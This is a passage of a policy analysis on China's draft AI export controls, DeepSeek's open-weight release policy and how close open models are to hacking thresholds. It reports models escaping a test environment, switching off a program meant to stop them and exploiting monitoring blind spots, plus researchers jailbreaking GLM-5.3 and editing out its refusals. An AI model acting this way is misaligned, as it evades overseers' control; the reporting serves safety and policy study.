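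The draft lists finding software flaws separately and only restricts it, because defenders use the same skill. If a model can both find flaws and write malicious code, as one at OpenAI's "Critical" level could, its developer would have an obvious reason to describe it as a flaw finder and apply for a licence. A strict regulator could reply that it also writes malicious code.

None of the published summaries lists an AI entry for models that help people make biological weapons. The draft would ban the export of certain methods for altering pathogens, including growing them repeatedly to give them new abilities, but it lists these methods under biomedicine. Releasing a language model that can teach the methods isn't obviously the same as exporting them, so a model could reach Anthropic's CB-2 threshold without clearly falling under any of the proposed bans.

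Models trained on "core data" are also on the prohibited list. Colville defines core data as information whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or the public interest. Because the entry is meant to protect secrets, it would stop a company from exporting a harmless forecasting model trained on such data, but not a dangerous model trained on the public web.

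### Which models need a licence

The main restricted entry covers the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and use. A model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

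In October, no Chinese model was thought to meet the computing test of 10²⁶ training operations. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the limit. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual formula (operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens) it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training data to meet the test.

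The parameter test covers more models because Chinese developers build very large models that activate only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. ChinaTalk lists four entries above 2 trillion parameters, which are Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. It lists none from DeepSeek or Z.ai, though their next models could easily be that large. A company could also deliberately stay under the limit, since it chooses how large to make its models.

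The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and allows other measures. It doesn't name a ranking, and rankings often differ. Colville points out that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was first on OpenRouter's list of most-used models. A cheap model could therefore need a licence because it is popular, even if several others are more capable.

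Reports differ on how these tests relate to a test for "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict models that were trained on important data and also had either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. On that reading, a huge model trained only on public text would be exempt.

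That reading looks wrong. Working from the draft's annex, Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate entry, and say its exceptions don't automatically exempt a model from the entry on core technology. They describe size, computing and ability as alternative criteria. National Law Review and ChinaTalk read the draft the same way. So under the draft, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model would need a licence whatever its training data, and a 30-billion-parameter model could need one because of its data alone.

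The important-data entry exempts data that anyone can legally obtain. It also allows important data to make up as much as 0.1% of the training data if the model doesn't substantially improve research on the field's core technology, the company takes security measures and the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. If regulators measure the share in tokens, 30 trillion tokens of training data could include 30 billion tokens of important data, which may be why the exception has those other conditions.

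### Automatic licences

In published answers to journalists, the ministry promises "automatic licensing" for open-source releases that need a licence, and describes the process as 即报即出, roughly "report it and export it". It also says the rules would not cover technology already in the public domain. National Law Review points out that this exemption wouldn't cover a first release, because the weights aren't public until the developer publishes them. The developer would need the automatic licence to publish them the first time, but no licence after that.

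Nobody outside the ministry knows how automatic these licences will be. Chinese law already provides for automatic licences on goods, which the government uses to monitor trade, but Colville found no such procedure for technology. He reports that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. An ordinary licence can take much longer. After China put export controls on rare earths in April 2025, slow licensing severely disrupted supplies abroad.

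The proposed treatment depends heavily on how a restricted model reaches foreign users:

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence |
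| Delivers the weights privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

Under the last two rows, a Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one bank in Singapore, but would use the simplified procedure to give them to the whole world. If the aim were to prevent misuse or protect trade secrets, the bank would get the easier procedure, because the developer can check who it is and limit what it does with the weights. The open-source exception makes sense mainly as a way to support such releases.

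The draft would also discourage the safer compromise of licensing weights privately to a few trusted hosts, because that would take more paperwork than publishing them. A closed API would take the least paperwork, so the rules do give companies a slight incentive to keep their flagship models closed. Alibaba could probably keep Qwen4-Max in its data centres in Singapore and Virginia under an automatic licence.

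### How the rules would treat three models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the 2-trillion limit, but the rules would not apply to its weights because Moonshot published them in July and they are already in the public domain. Moonshot's unpublished training methods and a successor to K3 could still need a licence. If Moonshot had released K3 after the rules took effect, it would have needed an automatic licence, unless K3 fell under one of the bans.

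A model with 1.9 trillion parameters that isn't in the top ten of any relevant ranking would meet neither the size test nor the ranking test. If it used 70 billion parameters at a time, it would need about 240 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10²⁶ operations, which is far beyond normal practice. Its developer could publish it without a special licence unless another entry applied, such as those on important data, AI agents or finding software flaws.

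A model outside the top ten could still be dangerous. The top-ten test compares a model with its competitors, so the ability needed to qualify rises every year. Suppose the ten best models in 2028 are all far better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra was in 2026. The eleventh could match Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical", and still not need a licence. OpenAI's threshold, by contrast, is meant to describe an absolute level of danger.

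The third case is a model with 30 billion parameters and extensive training in cyberattacks. It is far too small to trigger the size and computing tests, though it might need a licence if it ranked in the top ten for a specialised skill. The outcome depends mainly on whether the ban on malicious code covers it. If it does, the developer cannot publish the model. If officials treat it only as a tool for finding flaws, the developer can apply for an automatic licence.

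The draft's main strength is that at least one of its bans depends on what an AI system can do, regardless of its size. A ban based only on computing power would miss the small model. But the developer makes the initial classification, and the ministry doesn't explain in its answers whether the developer should test the model as released or after someone has removed its refusals. A model that refuses 95% of attack requests might have a low success rate in the first test and a high one in the second.

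Fine-tuning creates another gap, because training a published model in another country isn't an export from China. A company could legally publish a general coding model, and the following week someone abroad could train it to attack computers. To prevent this, officials would have to consider what users could turn a model into before approving its release, and an automatic licence leaves little time for that.

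### Limiting danger or protecting technology

There is evidence that the ministries want to limit dangerous releases. In its answers, the Commerce Ministry lists safety before openness and warns that malicious code technology could threaten China and "the shared security of humanity" (translated in Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The ministry also mentions non-state groups as possible attackers. The malicious code entry is a complete ban, whereas a licence requirement would have been enough to protect a commercial advantage. Several Chinese developers had already reduced their models' offensive cyber skills by November.

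Most of the draft better fits the other explanation, that Beijing is protecting valuable technology. In 2020, China added algorithms to the same catalogue after the Trump administration tried to force a sale of TikTok's American business. More recent additions include battery materials. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The new draft lists AI alongside gene therapy and solar panels, where Chinese companies are also strong. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, unnamed Chinese experts say regular updates are needed to prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

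The draft would also make it harder for foreigners to buy Chinese AI companies, whether or not those companies' AI is dangerous. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. According to ChinaTalk, the new rules would let Beijing use export controls to stop such a deal, even if the company had moved abroad.

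The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which may be the clearest sign that the catalogue is meant to protect trade secrets rather than prevent misuse. There is little point in guarding a method that competitors have already improved on, but a model that can write working attacks can still do harm after a better one appears.

The two motives probably explain different parts of the draft. The ban on malicious code looks like a safety measure, though officials may apply it narrowly. The licence for large models looks like a way to protect technology and monitor exports, with a generous exception for open source because Beijing still wants Chinese models to spread. Colville also expects open-source releases to continue under the automatic procedure, but warns that the ministries would gain the power to delay or block one later.

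That power matters more than the current exception because officials could keep the rules and stop approving some automatic licences, or require safety tests first. Either change would probably take much less time than writing a new law. Developers may respond by publishing early, which could briefly speed up the releases the draft is supposed to control. ChinaTalk notes that the exclusion for public technology already gives them a reason to release their largest models before the rules are final.

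### Harm inside China and harm abroad

Beijing could care a great deal about AI misuse and still allow releases that are dangerous for other countries. The targets the ministry names are critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and it seems mainly concerned with China's own. Some of the other entries have an even more domestic purpose. They cover voice recognition for security work, translation systems for languages spoken in China, and tools that detect fake content in data crossing the country's border.

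An export ban also wouldn't restrict domestic use, so a Chinese security agency could keep using an attack model that companies may not send abroad. Beijing may consider this the best result, because China would have a capability its opponents lacked. The ban would also keep the model away from criminals abroad, which would benefit foreigners, though they would face another state with that capability.

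China's interests diverge more from other countries' when it can protect itself before a release. Suppose publishing a model would do 100 units of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. China has about 17% of that population, so it would suffer 17 units and other countries 83. Publishing would also bring China 10 units of benefit from wider use of its technology. All these numbers except the population share are invented.

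- Without preparation: 10 − 17 = −7, so a self-interested government blocks the release.
- If Chinese organisations first repair their systems and cut their losses to 5 units: 10 − 5 = +5, so it allows the release.

Other countries still suffer 83 units. They would suffer less if Chinese developers shared the fixes, because much of the world runs the same browsers and operating systems. Z.ai did some of this when it issued warnings before releasing GLM-5.3. But a government that thinks only of its own networks has no reason to delay a release until hospitals in Brazil have installed the fixes.

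Attacks abroad using Chinese models haven't visibly stopped Chinese releases so far. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek completed its registered release the same month. The attacks may not have involved abilities that the draft would ban, so this is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a much more dangerous model. But it suggests that damage to foreigners alone is not enough to make Beijing act against a favoured company.

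Beijing would find a very dangerous model harder to ignore, because a pathogen would cross borders, malicious software often spreads beyond its original target, and a foreign government might blame China for an attack carried out with a Chinese model. China's interests move closer to other countries' as the harm gets larger and harder to control, which is a reason to expect Beijing to respond more strictly to biological risk than to ordinary cybercrime. The draft is nonetheless clearer about malicious code than about AI and pathogens.

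### Safety standards and talks with Washington

Other official steps suggest that the concern goes beyond trade. In September 2026 China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Earlier versions were guidance, with no penalty for companies that ignored them. Ding and Anderson report that in early November the National Development and Reform Commission said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. An official there said the aim was to build security into models during development. Such standards could eventually determine what a developer has to test before it gets an automatic licence.

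China has also begun to discuss the problem with the United States. After Xi and Trump met in September, Washington announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. In its October answers, the Commerce Ministry said China wants to work with other countries against the uncontrolled spread of AI technology. It also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so Beijing is still using access to its technology to win partners.

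Export licences could make an agreement between China and the United States easier to keep. Beijing can't credibly promise that Chinese companies will withhold dangerous weights unless it has the legal power to stop them, and the draft would provide that power. Compliance would also be easier to check than under most arms control agreements, because anyone can see when a company posts a model on Hugging Face. But China would presumably want a similar promise in return, and in August American officials exempted open-weight models even from voluntary safety tests.

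## The view that developers will hold back dangerous models themselves

A developer could also withhold a dangerous model before any ministry asks it to. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy under which it may keep the weights of some future models private. In May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had not discussed the dangers of advanced AI with his investors. The policy is the best evidence so far that a developer committed to open weights can come to share some of the closed laboratories' fears.

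The evidence became weaker within a day. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that by 4 December DeepSeek had taken the document off its website and people were reading saved copies. Guancha gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may just be correcting the text, or it may be reconsidering it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company hasn't announced that any particular model will be closed.

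### What DeepSeek promised

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means using persuasion or deception to sway large populations or important decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), this includes a model copying itself, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals. The European Union's code of practice singles out the same four areas, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind.

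Before a release, DeepSeek asks what the model can do in each area, whether the model is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It answers these questions separately for downloadable weights and for its website and API, so a model could be approved for use on DeepSeek's servers but not for download. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it also tests the model with service-level safeguards switched off.

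That test improves on testing only the finished chatbot, but it may not go far enough, because switching off the server's filters leaves the trained refusals in the weights, and an attacker can remove those too. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (赵 and 刘, 2026) does not describe a further test on a copy of the model with those refusals removed.

刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. The distinction matters for accidents, in which nobody has deliberately changed the model, but much less for misuse, because a downloader can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning it.

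DeepSeek then places the model in one of three levels for each risk area:

| Level | Ability in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
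| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis, committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red line |

At L2, DeepSeek would also consider releasing the model in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

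A model's overall ranking doesn't affect its level. A small model that is poor at office work but excellent at virology could therefore be L3 for biological risk.

### Levels that move when other models improve

DeepSeek defines the levels by comparison with other models, so a model's level can change while its abilities stay the same. Suppose, using invented scores, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 in cyberattack and the frontier is at 80.

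- **A new model scores 70.** It is L2, so DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and the committee must approve the release.
- **DeepSeek publishes it.** The strongest open-weight model now scores 70, so another model that scores 69 is only L1. It would have been L2 before the release.
- **A closed laboratory then moves the frontier to 95.** A model that scores 80 falls from L3 to L2.

Other open-weight developers can also lower the levels of DeepSeek's models. If Moonshot published a model that scored 78, every DeepSeek model that scored below 78 would become L1 in that area.

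One reasonable argument for this is that a model that scores 69 gives attackers little extra help if they can already download one that scores 70. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, applies similar logic to theft. Some of its security requirements don't apply to a model that is worse than at least one open-weight model on the market, since a thief could download the better one.

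But a score doesn't measure how easy a model is to use. If the model that scores 70 needs fifteen data-centre chips and the one that scores 69 runs on a gaming graphics card, publishing the second could let far more people carry out an attack, yet DeepSeek would still class it as L1.

L3 may also apply very rarely to a company behind the frontier. Suppose the frontier rises by 2 points a month and DeepSeek is always six months behind. Its models would always be 12 points below the frontier, so they would never be L3, however dangerous they became. DeepSeek could still reach L3 in a single area where it is strong. But if Amodei is right that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, the L2 rules will matter much more than the stricter L3 rules, which attracted most of the headlines.

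It is also unclear how DeepSeek should measure the frontier. Its reference group is the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces, but the public versions of these models refuse many hacking tasks, which is why two of them scored near zero in Mistral's comparison. If DeepSeek used scores like these, the frontier would look so low that even a modest model would be L3. The same model might be L2 if DeepSeek used results from versions without those restrictions, because the frontier would be much higher.

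### How far the red lines limit the drift

The red-line analysis is supposed to check models against a fixed level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. That level shouldn't change just because a competitor has released a better model.

Guancha reports that DeepSeek based its red lines on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. There are five red lines across the four risk areas. Whether a model crosses one depends on where it runs, who might cause the harm and what the model enables them to do. A model that can write working cyberattacks is a smaller risk on a monitored server than as a download that any criminal group can run, so the same model could stay below a red line on DeepSeek's API but cross it if its weights were published.

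To continue the example, suppose the red line for cyberattack is a score of 90 and DeepSeek considers 15 points a sufficient margin at L3. Real red-line analysis involves more than one score, but this simplified case shows how the two parts of the policy interact.

- With the frontier at 80, a model that scores 80 is L3. It is only 10 points below the red line, so DeepSeek keeps the weights private.
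- When the frontier moves to 95, the same model becomes L2. DeepSeek explicitly requires the documented margin only at L3, so 10 points may now be enough.
- A model that scores 91 is above the red line, and DeepSeek shouldn't publish it even though it is still below the frontier.

The red line therefore limits how far the standard can drift, but the levels still affect how close to the line DeepSeek may go.

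The policy has a larger gap at L1, where DeepSeek doesn't require a red-line analysis. Suppose another developer publishes an open-weight model that scores 93. A DeepSeek model that scores 91 is then L1, because it is below the strongest open-weight model. It needs only the ordinary evaluation, even though it is above the red line. That evaluation might still stop the release, and DeepSeek has said it won't release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But DeepSeek would no longer have to do the analysis designed to find such a risk. It could close this gap by requiring red-line analysis above a fixed level of ability, whatever others had published.

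DeepSeek's red lines can also change. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, the company says they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that DeepSeek acknowledges the lack of consensus and plans to revise the limits as expert opinion and international agreements develop. Revising them is reasonable because nobody knows exactly how much help with virology makes a catastrophe likely, but it also means that DeepSeek could move a red line just as a valuable model was about to cross it.

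### Who checks the result

DeepSeek's ethics committee decides whether the company may publish an L2 or L3 model. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Some of the people who approve a release will therefore have helped to build the model or be responsible for selling it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. Liang controls the company, so the committee would probably find it hard to block a release he strongly wanted.

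DeepSeek has to record the safety margin for an L3 model internally, but it doesn't have to publish the record. Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce safety rules they wrote themselves when those rules conflict with commercial interests. The same doubt applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which also judge their own models, but a mistaken release is harder to correct when the weights are public.

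*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to assess the V4-Pro model it released on 13 August. Concordia published the assessment on 25 November, about fifteen weeks after the release. Concordia also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so a second assessor that had no part in that work would be useful.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes tests by a Chinese AI safety group, which found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. But the model could still switch off a program meant to stop it and exploit blind spots in monitoring, both of which are close to what DeepSeek calls loss of control. It could also be tricked into obeying deceptive instructions during long tasks.

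Open weights make this kind of checking easier because a university can test the model itself without the developer's permission. But it can usually do so only after the weights are published, when its findings can affect only later releases.

### How much Chinese developers disclose

DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, a document describing a model and its testing, with every general-purpose release. If it keeps that promise, it will disclose more than most Chinese developers have so far. Actualno cites an October 2026 count in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

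Actualno doesn't explain what SemiAnalysis counted as a model or a safety result, and both definitions matter a lot. The total averages about 95 models per company, so it must include many small models and variants. If each company had released five flagships, there would be 45 in total, and the 31 sets of results could cover most of them or almost none. The figure shows that publishing safety results is rare, but not how often companies publish them for their most dangerous models.

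Companies may also run tests and keep the results to themselves. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks but not released it. Experts attributed such secrecy partly to caution among the authorities in Beijing, so the lack of a published safety report may reflect Chinese politics more than how carefully a company tested its model.

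Testing doesn't always lead to restraint, however. Parameter's *DeepSeek Flags Safety Bypass Risks in Open AI Models* reports that DeepSeek, in its own evaluation, rated its R1 model slightly above average for safety but "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. DeepSeek had published R1's weights with no way to make downloaders add those controls.

Secret tests also do little to reassure competitors. If DeepSeek privately found a model too dangerous and withheld it, Moonshot wouldn't know and might publish a similar model to gain an advantage. A public policy makes it easier for companies to hold back together. Z.ai and MiniMax promised in Seoul to publish such policies but missed the deadline, while DeepSeek published one without having promised to.

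### Releasing models with less hacking skill

Other Chinese companies have tried to make their models less dangerous while still releasing them. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. They quote Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, as saying that cyber ability, and soon biological ability, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

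Moonshot had a recent warning when its earlier Kimi K3 model broke out of a testing environment at the UK AI Security Institute. The model didn't try to attack other organisations' websites, but the researchers said the escape showed a lack of cybersecurity controls.

Z.ai took a different kind of precaution when it warned organisations about security flaws before publishing GLM-5.3. Such warnings help defenders against any attacker, including one who uses another company's model. But they protect only the organisations that receive them and fix the flaws in time, whereas a less capable model gives attackers less help against any target.

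The October export draft probably contributed to these changes. Cost was also a factor, because a company can remove some hacking skill and still sell the model to people who write software or process invoices. In the earlier release example, the expected harm was $1 billion and the developer bore 1% of it. Halving that harm would save society $500 million but the developer only $5 million. A purely self-interested developer would therefore accept at most $5 million in extra work and lost sales to halve it.

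Developers are therefore likely to take cheap precautions but may not take expensive ones. If weakening a model's hacking skills also made it noticeably worse at programming, the developer could lose far more than $5 million in sales. A developer that removed those skills could also lose security customers to Mistral, which advertises that Large 4 will carry out hacking exercises.

Ding and Anderson don't give scores for the Tencent and Moonshot models before and after the reductions. A small reduction might satisfy regulators without making much difference to an attacker. Outsiders can't easily measure the reductions because the companies haven't published the original versions.

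### Whether dangerous ability can stay out of the weights

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests still has the skill to carry them out. Filtering the training data instead removes harmful material before the model learns from it. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyber offence is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".

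Some of the best public evidence comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after removing text relevant to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than the unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated tasks. It was also far harder to train the knowledge into them than to restore it in models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training.

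The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so access to a library of papers could make up for some of the knowledge a model lacks. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it knows.

Filtering training data is probably less effective against hacking than against the making of pathogens. Making a pathogen depends partly on specialised facts that a developer can try to leave out, but finding a flaw in a browser depends largely on understanding ordinary code, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model's ability to program. Chinese developers have mostly announced reductions in cyber ability. They could probably achieve more lasting protection in biology, where defences also take longer to build.

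A developer can check whether its protections last by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) how they trained gpt-oss to perform as well as possible on dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

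This test suits open weights better than one that only switches off the server's filters, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. It can still underestimate the danger. Most attackers have less staff and computing power than OpenAI, but they can keep trying for years after a release, with better methods and data than OpenAI had in 2025.

The test also doesn't make a model any safer. gpt-oss passed largely because it was well behind the best closed models. If a flagship fails, its developer has to withhold the weights or try to remove the ability, and filtering the data at that point means training the model again. For a model like Large 4, using 3,800 chips for two months at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, this would cost about $16 million:

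- 3,800 chips × 24 hours × 60 days = about 5.5 million chip-hours.
- 5.5 million × $3 = about $16.4 million.

That is more than three times what the self-interested developer in the example would pay to halve the harm, and it excludes two months of lost sales. Filtering is much cheaper if the developer chooses it before training, without yet knowing how dangerous the model will be.

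## How close open-weight models are to the thresholds

Open-weight developers face these decisions only if they can build a model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. They usually match the closed laboratories' capabilities some months later, and that lag gives a rough idea of when they will have such a model to release.

### Estimates of the lag

On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January. Epoch compares models using a single score that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. Single comparisons like this are uncertain, because Kimi's margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much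 newer model than Gemini 3 Pro.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and reverse-engineering it. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On longer attacks against a simulated company network, it got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the longer attacks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

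The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found a longer lag. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI had chosen its nine tests before seeing any results, and developers had no access to two of them.

That probably explains much of the difference. Questions and answers from public tests circulate online, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that test results can overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on machines it rented and checking that it could reproduce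 some of DeepSeek's scores.

CAISI's method also shows how large a gap of eight months can be. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*) ÷ 400))**

V4 Pro's ability score was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

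Estimates of the gap differ even for the same model and skill. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap at six to seven months using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

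The longest recent figure for the lag, nine months, is a forecast and not a new measurement. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggests that limits on chips and distillation could stretch the lag to nine.

| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
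| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026, via The Straits Times | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, after GLM-5.3's August release | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | General | Chinese models | Up to 9 (forecast) |

All the measured lags describe how long open models took to match earlier closed models. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The best closed model was already at 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show how long open models would need to reach that score.

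### Official tests of hacking ability

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its main results from two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. The closed models' average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

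| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | 17 |
| Leading American models (closed) | About 76% | 28.5 |

The highest level in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, running any command the attacker chooses on the target. The leading closed models reached this level on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 reached it on none. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it initial access. Their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a security team would be harder to attack.

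Neither institute had much trouble with refusals. K3 attempted every task, and V4 Pro occasionally refused but complied when AISI asked again. CAISI tested the American models with their service-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after those results. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it withheld the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

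Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to trusted defenders in April because the model could build complete attacks without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an openly available model can now do this too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, even if the attempts were independent. The article also reports that on a harder private test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash never succeeded.

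Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, so its results need outside support. CAISI provides some, as it also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. CAISI's estimated lag of about four months would put GLM-5.3 near the level of the best closed models in April.

At least one open model is roughly as good at building browser attacks as a model that a closed laboratory restricted as too dangerous for general release. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work added little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. When they edited the weights to remove refusals, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests.

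Nobody has published evidence that an open model has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 long attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical, completed nine of ten in a separate test that was not identical. Researchers have caught both Chinese and American models ignoring instructions and trying to get around restrictions.

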